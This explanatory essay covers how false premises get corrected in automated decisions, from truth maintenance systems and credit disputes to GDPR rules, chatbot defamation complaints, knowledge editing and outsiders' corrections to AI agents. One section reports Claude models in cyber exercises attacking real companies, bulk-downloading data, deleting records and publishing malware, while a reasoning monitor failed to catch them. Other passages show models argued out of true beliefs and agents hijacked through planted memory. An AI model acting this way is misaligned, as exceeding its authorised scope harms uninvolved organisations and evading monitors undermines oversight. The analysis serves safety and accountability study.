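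*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a component that records why a reasoning program believes each claim. Each record, called a justification, lists the claims that support a conclusion. A claim is "in" if the program currently believes it and "out" if it doesn't. When the program drops a claim, the component finds every conclusion that used it. A conclusion stays in if it has another justification whose claims are all in. Otherwise it goes out too, and the component repeats the check on the conclusions that depended on it.

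If the agency's system worked this way, its file on Maria might contain these entries:

| Claim | Recorded justification | After Maria's correction |
|---|---|---|
| The eviction case is Maria's | Her name matches the tenant's | Out |
| A court evicted Maria | The case is hers, and it ended in eviction | Out |
| Maria is a high risk | A court evicted her | Out |
| The agency should reject her | She is a high risk | Out |
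| She has rented her present flat for 26 months | She said so in her application | In |

Maria's birth certificate shows that the eviction case belongs to someone else, so the system drops the first claim and the next three, which depend on it. Nobody has to search the file for other claims that rely on the error. The system keeps the length of her tenancy because that never depended on the eviction.

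Suppose Maria also has a low credit score, which the system has recorded as a second justification for "high risk". Removing the eviction then doesn't reverse the rejection, but the file shows why, so she knows to check the score next.

The component must also rule out circular support. If the agency's system saved the rejection and later counted it as a sign of risk, the rejection and the risk rating would justify each other even after the eviction was removed. Doyle's system avoided this by requiring every chain of justifications to start from something that didn't depend on the conclusion.

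De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labelled each claim with the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. Let M be the assumption that the case is Maria's, E that it ended in eviction, and S that her credit score is right. The label for the rejection is

L = {{M, E}, {S}}

The rejection holds if the system currently makes all the assumptions in at least one of these sets. If it drops M, it still has E and S, and S is enough for a rejection. If the score also turns out to be wrong, only E remains and the rejection fails. The system can check this by comparing sets, without repeating any of its reasoning.

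De Kleer's system also keeps a list of assumptions that contradict each other, so that it won't combine them again. For example, the claim that the case is Maria's contradicts her date of birth. A screening company with such a list could avoid attaching the same case to her file next year.

Withdrawing a claim is not the same as asserting its opposite. Once the system drops "A court evicted Maria", it has no reason to think she was evicted, but it hasn't established that she never was.

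Correcting the error inside the program doesn't change anything outside it. The system may withdraw the rejection on Tuesday, after the agency let the flat to someone else on Monday. Similarly, ending income averaging under Robodebt prevented new false debts but didn't return the money the Australian government had already collected.

### What language models do when someone withdraws a claim

Truth maintenance works when a program draws each conclusion by an explicit step and records that step. A language model reads Maria's whole file and writes "high risk" without recording which lines led to it. It will give reasons if asked, but they may not be the ones that produced the rating. The software then usually saves the conclusion as an ordinary sentence, so someone who later corrects the eviction record has no link from it to the conclusion.

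Simply telling the model to disregard a claim is unreliable. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest task was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. The models always chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority and asked again.

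The models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score. Some responses seemed to treat the original candidate's loss of priority as disqualification and compared only the other candidates. Doyle's component avoids this mistake by looking for a second justification.

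Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling models to consider the remaining evidence added only about three percentage points on average across four tasks. Training on the same kind of task helped more, but it improved results on other tasks only modestly. The newest commercial models may do better than these ten. Even so, it seems safer for the letting agency to rerun Maria's application from a corrected file than to tell the model to ignore the eviction, because the new run would contain neither the false claim nor the old answer.

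Rerunning one application doesn't find the other conclusions that relied on the same error. To find them, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied truth maintenance to an agent's memory. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded, then follows links to memories that depended on it, such as restaurant suggestions, and marks those as doubtful or out of date. It keeps the original text, so it can still answer questions about where the user used to live.

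An agent using this system made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Following the links may have contributed little to this result, since the agent made only 11 errors without that step, and the difference could be due to chance. Removing a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions of that kind from 3 to 50. Each test case had only six memories, so the model usually received the new fact whether or not the system had marked the old ones. The links might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries.

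In testing, a system that rewrote outdated memories answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. An agency that overwrites a false record this way may be unable to tell Maria what it believed when it rejected her.

The main obstacle is getting the links. Wang and colleagues supplied them by hand and call extracting them from ordinary text an unsolved problem. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that looks for dependencies only when new information arrives. It identifies earlier statements that might be affected, then compares each with the original observations. For example, if a user changes their destination, a recommendation for the old one no longer applies, but a chat about train travel leaves their itinerary as it was. The method avoids recording every link in advance, but if it misses one, the old conclusion stays in place.

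A letting agency could get some of the benefit with less effort by saving a list of the records the model received for each decision. The list would include records that didn't affect the decision, but the agency could use it to find and rerun every decision for which the model received the wrong court case. Jain's premise governance would keep a more precise list, although its main purpose is to block actions beforehand.

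### What happens after people dispute a credit report

In 2015 the FTC followed up its study of 1,001 people's credit reports, described earlier, to see whether the bureaus' corrections had lasted. Researchers obtained new reports a year later for 202 people whose files had changed, and found only two cases in which a negative item that a bureau had removed was back.

The FTC surveyed 121 people with at least one unresolved credit report dispute. Thirty-seven now accepted that the credit bureau was right, but 84 still believed that something in their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) lists their reasons. Most often, people thought the error wasn't important or had lost interest (40% of the abandoned disputes). In another 23%, they didn't have time. Forty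 per cent of the 121 said that the bureau had never told them it was leaving the entry unchanged, though some may have forgotten the letter or thrown it away.

The follow-up covered only the bureaus' own files, so it can't show whether a lender that had already bought a false report looked at the application again.

More recent figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, 88% of all its complaints, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The most common complaint was about incorrect information, and some people said they had lost jobs or flats because of errors. Companies closed 40% of the complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, and 51% with only an explanation. People also complained more often about debts they didn't recognise appearing, or reappearing,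 on their reports.

These figures can't show how common errors are. Credit repair firms send complaints for their customers, some people write complaints with AI tools, and some complaints dispute accurate debts. The CFPB warns that its data doesn't reliably reflect what consumers experience, partly because companies have used different definitions of relief.

Credit bureaus and the people who complain about them disagree about who has already tried to correct an error. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people with complaints against the three large bureaus said they had raised the problem with the bureau first. Equifax recently confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian reported prior disputes slightly more often than consumers did. A person may therefore have to prove both that an entry is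 false and that they disputed it.

Pressure from regulators seems to affect how often credit bureaus resolve complaints in consumers' favour. ProPublica analysed complaints up to February 2026 and found that Experian resolved nearly 20% this way in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Both rates fell as the Trump administration was cutting back the CFPB. Equifax showed no similar decline. Days before the administration took office, it had agreed to a binding order to improve its handling of disputes. The bureaus blame illegitimate complaints, and TransUnion points to a change in how it processes complaints from third parties. But Equifax presumably received many illegitimate complaints too.

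An error can outlast a correction at its source, as in a case ProPublica describes. The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she didn't owe it. All three credit bureaus still told her they had verified the debt, and she sued them in January 2026.

### The duty to tell recipients

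Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data to tell each recipient of that data about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell that person who the recipients are.

Suppose Maria lives in Vienna and a screening company has sold the false eviction record to five letting agencies. When the company corrects the record, it has to notify all five without waiting for her to find them. If it doesn't, she can ask for their names and write to them herself. Under the American FCRA, the company would have to notify only the recipients she names, and only if they received the report in the past six months, or the past two years if it was for employment.

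Notification is a good way to fix copies of a claim, but it does less to fix conclusions drawn from it, because Article 19 doesn't require a letting agency to recalculate a risk score or reopen an application. The agency's own duty of accuracy should lead it to correct a score based on the wrong eviction, but Maria may have to ask. Colorado's draft rules would go further by requiring the agency to repeat the decision with the right data.

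The duty is harder to apply to a chatbot. If ChatGPT makes a false claim about someone, the recipients include everyone who asked about that person, and OpenAI would have to search users' conversations to find them.

### False claims that come from the model itself

Some of a chatbot's false claims come from the model's parameters, also known as weights, rather than from a record, so there is no entry to correct.

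In 2023, ChatGPT gave the wrong title and date for an article by Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, and credited him with others he hadn't written. When he asked OpenAI to correct the title and date, the company replied that it was "unable to change the information" but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023), filed with the Polish regulator, quotes the reply. The regulator opened an investigation that September, and in February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for ChatGPT in most of Europe (ITPro, *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*).

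In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI again said that it could block information about the person but could not correct it. The regulator decided that the case was not its responsibility alone, and the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year.

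Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. noyb (2025) filed a complaint asking the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him.

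This case has also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it. A preliminary legal question is whether an invented claim counts as personal data. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. Here, ChatGPT presented the murders as fact.

Blocking a name would stop ChatGPT from repeating such a story, which may be all a private person wants. For a researcher like Olejnik, it also removes true information about his work, and it could affect other people with the same name. Even with the name blocked, the model may still act on the error. An agent screening job applicants could mistake Holmen for a murderer and reject him without printing his name.

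Even if the fine-tuning that noyb requested stops the model from calling Holmen a murderer, it might not prevent another false story about him. The model may have learned Olejnik's wrong article title from somewhere, but it probably didn't learn the false claim about Holmen. It seems more likely that it had learned little about him and generated a plausible story. The fine-tuning would need to teach it to respond that it doesn't know who he is.

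### Editing a fact in the weights

If a model has learned a particular false fact, researchers can try to change it by knowledge editing, which alters a small part of the weights without retraining the whole model. A well-known method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, by a matrix of weights W. The result, Wk, contains information that the model recalls about the subject. The researchers calculate the result v that would make the model give the right answer, then change the weights to

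W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. C summarises the layer's usual inputs, and using it keeps the average change to other facts small.

Correcting one fact in a model may still leave related facts wrong or damage facts that were right. Suppose a model places a company's head office in Leeds, and a developer corrects this to York. The model should then name York when asked which station is nearest to the office, but its answer about who founded the company shouldn't change. Researchers call an edit's consequences for other facts "ripple effects".

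RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, uses 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact also updates the facts that depend on it. Methods that change the model's weights scored below 50%, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). Larger models did better, and edits about obscure subjects caused fewer problems than edits about famous ones, so corrections about private individuals may work somewhat better. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical generalisation, or drawing the right consequences from the new fact, as the hardest part. Unlike a truth maintenance system, a neural network keeps no record of which conclusions depend on which facts, so it can't use one to find the conclusions that a correction affects.

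Side effects remain a problem in newer tests. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits on several models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. After successful edits, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models correctly answered only 41 to 65% of questions about other facts on the same subject. Diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words, scored 51 to 73%. The comparison is rough because the number of successful edits ranged from 18 to 99.

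Edits can also disturb facts in unrelated fields. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured how closely 11,427 facts overlap inside several models to predict which ones an edit would disturb. On average, their predictions correlated with the observed effects 62% better than those of an earlier method. A developer could use such predictions to choose which facts to test again after an edit, but they don't stop the edit from disturbing them. If a company edited its model for thousands of people who complained, it might create new errors about other people.

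### Looking the fact up

A system can avoid many of these problems by looking facts up in a source that people can edit. If the source lists York, the model reads "York" just before it answers and can work out the nearest station from that. The same survey reports that, on RippleEdits, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. A correction to the source reaches every later answer that uses it, without changing anything else the model has learned.

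A corrected source helps only if the model accepts it over its own memory. The tests of false search results described earlier suggest that models often do, although the same tendency is dangerous when the source is wrong. In its complaint, noyb accepts that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story about Holmen now that it can search the web, but points out that the original conversation still exists.

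A system that looks facts up will pick up corrections only if it checks the source each time it makes a decision. If Maria's letting agency saves a copy of her court record and the court later corrects the original, the agency's copy will still contain the error. The agency should therefore check the court's current record before each new decision. It should also keep a dated copy of the record it used when it rejected Maria, because she may need it to show why she was rejected.

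## Corrections from people who are not the agent's user

A user who sees that an assistant has the wrong idea can type a correction, but other people affected by the agent's actions usually can't. They have no account or settings page with the company that runs the agent, and they may think a person sent the email or refused the application. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives examples such as the recipient of an email that an agent wrote and the owner of an account that an agent changed through another company's software. Maria Lopez is better placed than many of them, because she at least knows which letting agency rejected her.

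Companies seldom disclose harmful incidents involving their AI systems. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined 1,901 such incidents involving AI systems from companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to report them to the public.

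### Real companies mistaken for part of an exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise required a model to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The false premise came from the people the models were working for, but acting on it harmed organisations that had no part in the exercises.

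Claude Opus 4.7 made much the same mistake as Maria's letting agency. It found a company with the same name as the fictional target of its exercise and recognised that the company was real. But it assumed that the exercise covered this company because the name matched and it could reach the company's systems. Over four runs it attacked the company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anyone who worked there could have said that the company had never agreed to take part. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

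Claude Mythos 5 acted on a different premise, that the internet it had reached was a simulation. It published harmful software in a public repository, where 15 outside machines installed it, and then entered a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The model interpreted these installations as scripted events in the exercise, and so took the outsiders' reactions as evidence for its false premise.

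The model could have recognised that it was dealing with real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the incident with changed evidence to see what would have stopped the attack. Adding signs of a real system when the model was about to commit to publishing the software raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It worked better to tell the model directly, in one added line, that the machine was live on the public internet. The model then never continued by its original route, though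 in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

The timing of a correction mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder, as if from the user, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since.

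None of the affected organisations had a way to send the model such a message. The repository removed the harmful software within an hour, which protected other people who might have installed it. But the removal did not correct the model's premise, and the model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

They also couldn't rely on Anthropic to notice. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in tests. Anthropic has now notified everyone affected, but it didn't discover one January 2026 incident until August, so the organisations involved weren't told for at least six months.

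### What an outsider would need

Suppose a system administrator at one of these companies had noticed the intrusion while it was going on. To correct the agent's premise, the administrator would have needed to know:

- that an AI agent was acting, rather than a human intruder
- who operated it
- that the agent thought the company was part of an exercise
- where to send a correction that could stop it

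A message is more useful when its sender knows the agent's premise. The operator could ignore "Stop attacking us", because the target in a realistic exercise might say the same thing. "We are a real company and have no agreement with you" gives the operator a claim to check.

The contact point also needs some control over the action. Rijo (2026), in *Italy's Garante fines Barbuti €5,000 for texts sent after erasure request*, describes a request to delete personal data sent to an Italian company's e-commerce inbox in June 2024. Nobody answered, and the company kept sending advertising texts. An agent could do more serious harm, such as deleting a company's records, in the time it takes someone to forward an email.

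After a credible report, a person or a separate program should be able to suspend the agent, and the operator can settle the facts afterwards. This would be safer than relying on the correction to persuade the model, because a message that arrives at a random moment may soon lose its effect, as the reminder did in Anthropic's replays.

### Agent identifiers and contact channels

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that could provide some of this. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent and could carry other information, such as what that copy has permission to do. Identity binding would link the agent to a person or company accountable for it. The name wouldn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if someone needed to take legal action.

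They also propose a system for people and other agents to report incidents, and ways to undo an agent's actions, as a bank can void a fraudulent payment. Some actions can't be undone, such as a robot causing physical harm. Easy reversals might also make operators less careful, since somebody else would bear part of the loss from their mistakes.

An agent's ID alone would not let an outsider correct anything. Chan and colleagues leave open whether someone with an agent's ID should be allowed to contact the agent. They also found that existing public systems for reporting AI incidents do not commit governments or companies to respond. IDs also carry risks: attackers could use them to target particular agents, and a loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

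Chocron, Gressel and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent that has no public ID. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, start from the fact that the evidence is split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account controls it, while the company that hosts the language model sees the account but not what happens outside. Their method connects the two:

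1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts an unusual piece of text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it.
3. The agent passes the text to its language model, and the company hosting the model logs it.
4. The authorised body asks the host to search a short period of its logs for the text.
5. The host finds the account, and can then warn the operator or suspend the agent.

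This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide. An operator could rewrite incoming text to remove such markers, so the researchers also developed signals based on the content that the agent needs for its task. But the method can't trace an agent whose language model runs entirely on its operator's own computers, and it works only if the agent is still reading new material when the authorised body gets involved.

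The researchers illustrate the problem with a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but had no standard way to discover that an OpenAI agent was responsible and ask OpenAI to intervene. The companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met. Tracing might also have helped with the Claude incidents. Anthropic had the transcripts but didn't know which ones to look at, and eventually searched about 481 million of them. A victim's report with one unusual string and a time would have greatly narrowed the search.

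Companies have started to adopt identifiers, though mainly to manage their own agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and WSO2's Agent Manager among services for controlling the identity and access of agents that organisations deploy. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a standard that agents use to communicate and coordinate tasks. These tools could help an operator find and disconnect an agent after a complaint, but someone who isn't the agent's user still has to work out where to complain.

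Wider adoption may need legal pressure, because the operator pays for an identifier that mostly benefits other people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for requiring identifiers at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. The identifiers would also have to be hard to fake. If an agent can pass itself off as another company's, an outsider may send the correction to a company that doesn't control the agent.

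### A refused loan in Italy

People who know the outcome of a decision may still not know who made it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, adopted two decisions about such a case on 7 October 2026. The European Data Protection Board published a summary of them on 10 November.

An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, applied for a loan through its staff portal. The loan carried Poste's BancoPosta brand, but the lender was Deutsche Bank, which refused her. According to Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, she complained that the form had no space for her salary because Poste gave the bank that figure directly. If the figure had been wrong, she might not have known to correct it.

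In their contracts, Poste and the bank had described each other as processors, companies that handle data only on another's behalf. The Garante found that both were controllers, meaning each used the data for its own purposes. They therefore had to tell applicants that each received data from the other. The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. Poste had defended its short privacy notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the idea that people stop reading privacy information when they get too much of it, but the Garante didn't accept that as a reason to leave out the lender.

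In Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), Kerry Thornhill explains why the name matters. An applicant who knows only the intermediary will send her questions to the company that didn't decide. The Garante went no further than this in its decisions. It didn't find that software made the decision about the applicant, or assess whether she got adequate reasons. But software could make the same problem worse, since a letting agency, a screening company and an AI vendor might each hold part of Maria's file.

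### Premises that mention someone else

The loan case also shows how an explanation can invade someone's privacy. The bank told the Garante that it could send Poste a note explaining why it had refused a loan, so that Poste could tell the applicant. Contestability reports that the note in this case contained information from a credit database. The applicant said that the bank had entered her income and existing debts where colleagues who handled loans could see them.

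Showing Maria the eviction record creates a similar conflict, because the record is about another woman. A full copy might reveal where that woman lived and how much rent she owed. But if the agency hides everything about the other woman, Maria can't tell what to dispute.

Under European law, organisations are expected to deal with this conflict rather than use it as an excuse to withhold records. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) describes the case of an Italian fraud victim who wanted recordings of his calls to his bank so that he could contest a transfer of about €10,000. The bank provided them only after the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had opened proceedings, and the Garante fined it €100,000. It held that customers can get such recordings on request, but that the bank must respect the rights of anyone else involved. In another case, Mondaq reports, the Garante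 sanctioned a company that had withheld work emails from a former employee and obscured some data without a specific justification. An organisation that blacks out part of a record should therefore be able to explain why.

Maria doesn't need most of the other woman's details. The agency could ask for Maria's date of birth and past addresses, compare them with the court record, and tell her which ones match. It could add the city and year of the case without giving the tenant's address. The street check in the retail test follows the same principle. Agents in that test had revealed one customer's data to the other by listing both customers. The agency should also confirm Maria's identity before it tells her anything, or a stranger could use the procedure to look up her file.

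### False corrections

If outsiders can stop an agent with a true correction, they can also try to stop it with a false one. Someone with an eviction on their record can say that it belongs to another person, and a company can lie about a competitor. The model may not be good at judging which claims to accept.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model has only patterns from its training and so can't really know anything, rather than offering evidence against the claims. They also cited the model's earlier concessions against it.

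All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, held out longer. Some resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on the earlier models, but they still gave way to arguments about whether a model can know things.

The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues put the same 20 challenges to each model in one long conversation and repeated the conversation five times. They counted a challenge as successful if it worked in any of the five, even if the model only suspended judgment, which is less serious than accepting that 2 + 2 = 5. Models have also changed since February. And a model that withdraws a claim in conversation might not act as if the claim were false.

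Even so, the result looks worse next to the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept a false premise despite strong evidence against it, while these models gave up true claims without any such evidence. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differed. But Sokol and colleagues observed that their models kept a claim only when they could answer the challenge to it. A screening system that behaved this way would favour a dishonest applicant who argues well over an honest one who writes badly.

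A false claim can also outlast the conversation if the agent saves it to memory. Agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, and Chan and colleagues warn that attackers can use such material to hijack them. When an agent saves a claim from this material, the software should label it as an outsider's and treat it as a report to check rather than an instruction to follow.

### Three rules for a disputed claim

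An operator can avoid relying on the model's judgment by deciding in advance how the agent should handle disputes. The agent could accept every correction, require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, or mark the claim as contested and pause. To compare these rules, suppose that another applicant, Paul, really was evicted last year for not paying rent but, like Maria, tells the agency that the eviction record isn't his.

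| Rule | Maria, whose correction is true | Paul, whose correction is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the correction | The agency drops the record at once | The agency drops the record at once |
| Require evidence | She sends her birth certificate, and the agency drops the record | His birth certificate matches the record, so the agency keeps it |
| Mark as contested and pause | She may get the flat or lose it, depending on what the agency pauses | He may get the flat before anyone checks |

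Accepting every correction would help Maria, but it would make checking eviction records pointless for the agency, since anyone could remove one by denying it. The rule works better when a lie would do little harm. For example, if someone tells a shop's agent that it is texting the wrong number, the shop should stop texting that number.

Good evidence is something that honest people can easily provide and dishonest people can't. Suppose 100 people truthfully say that a record isn't theirs, and another 100 say so falsely. The agency asks for an official document showing a different date of birth from the one in the record. If 99 of the honest people and two of the liars can produce one, the share of accepted corrections that are true is

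99 / (99 + 2) ≈ 98%

The agency could also demand a certified letter from the court. That might catch the last two liars, but if 30 of the honest people couldn't get a letter in time, the agency would wrongly turn away 29 more people.

The "stakes" should mean the harm a false correction could do. If they meant the importance of the decision, Maria would have to prove more because she stands to lose a home. The agency should also compare the two dates of birth it already holds before asking her for anything.

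Pausing helps when nobody can settle the question immediately, but the agency has to choose what to pause. If it pauses Maria's whole application, it may let the flat to someone else while she waits. Setting aside only the eviction record means she can still get the flat, but it also means Paul can sign the lease before anyone finds out that he lied. The agency could deal with both of them by holding the flat for a day or two while it checks. Other applicants would have to wait, so the hold needs a time limit. If the agency still can't tell whose record it is by then, it should decide without the record, since it chose to rely on a source that it couldn't verify.

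Some organisations will want to refuse people like Paul access to their files, but EU law gives them little room to do so. In *Brillen Rottler*, as Provini explains, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can refuse even a first request for access as "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but only in exceptional circumstances. Schjødt, a law firm, notes that the Court also reaffirmed that people don't have to justify their requests. It seems right to be generous about access. Seeing the record doesn't help Paul much, because he already knows about his eviction, and the agency can still ask for evidence before it changes anything.

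An operator should require much weaker evidence to stop an agent from doing something irreversible than to make it do something new. If a stranger falsely says that the target of a cybersecurity exercise is a real company, the operator loses some time checking. If the stranger is telling the truth and the operator ignores them, the agent may destroy a real company's data. But if the stranger asks the agent to delete a record or reveal a customer's address, a lie could do serious harm, so the operator should require proof first.

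Some agents shouldn't stop whenever someone reports an error, because stopping can also do harm. Someone could send a false report to stop an agent that pays wages or orders medicine for a hospital. For work like this, the operator should have a person available to check reports quickly, and should suspend only the disputed payment or order.
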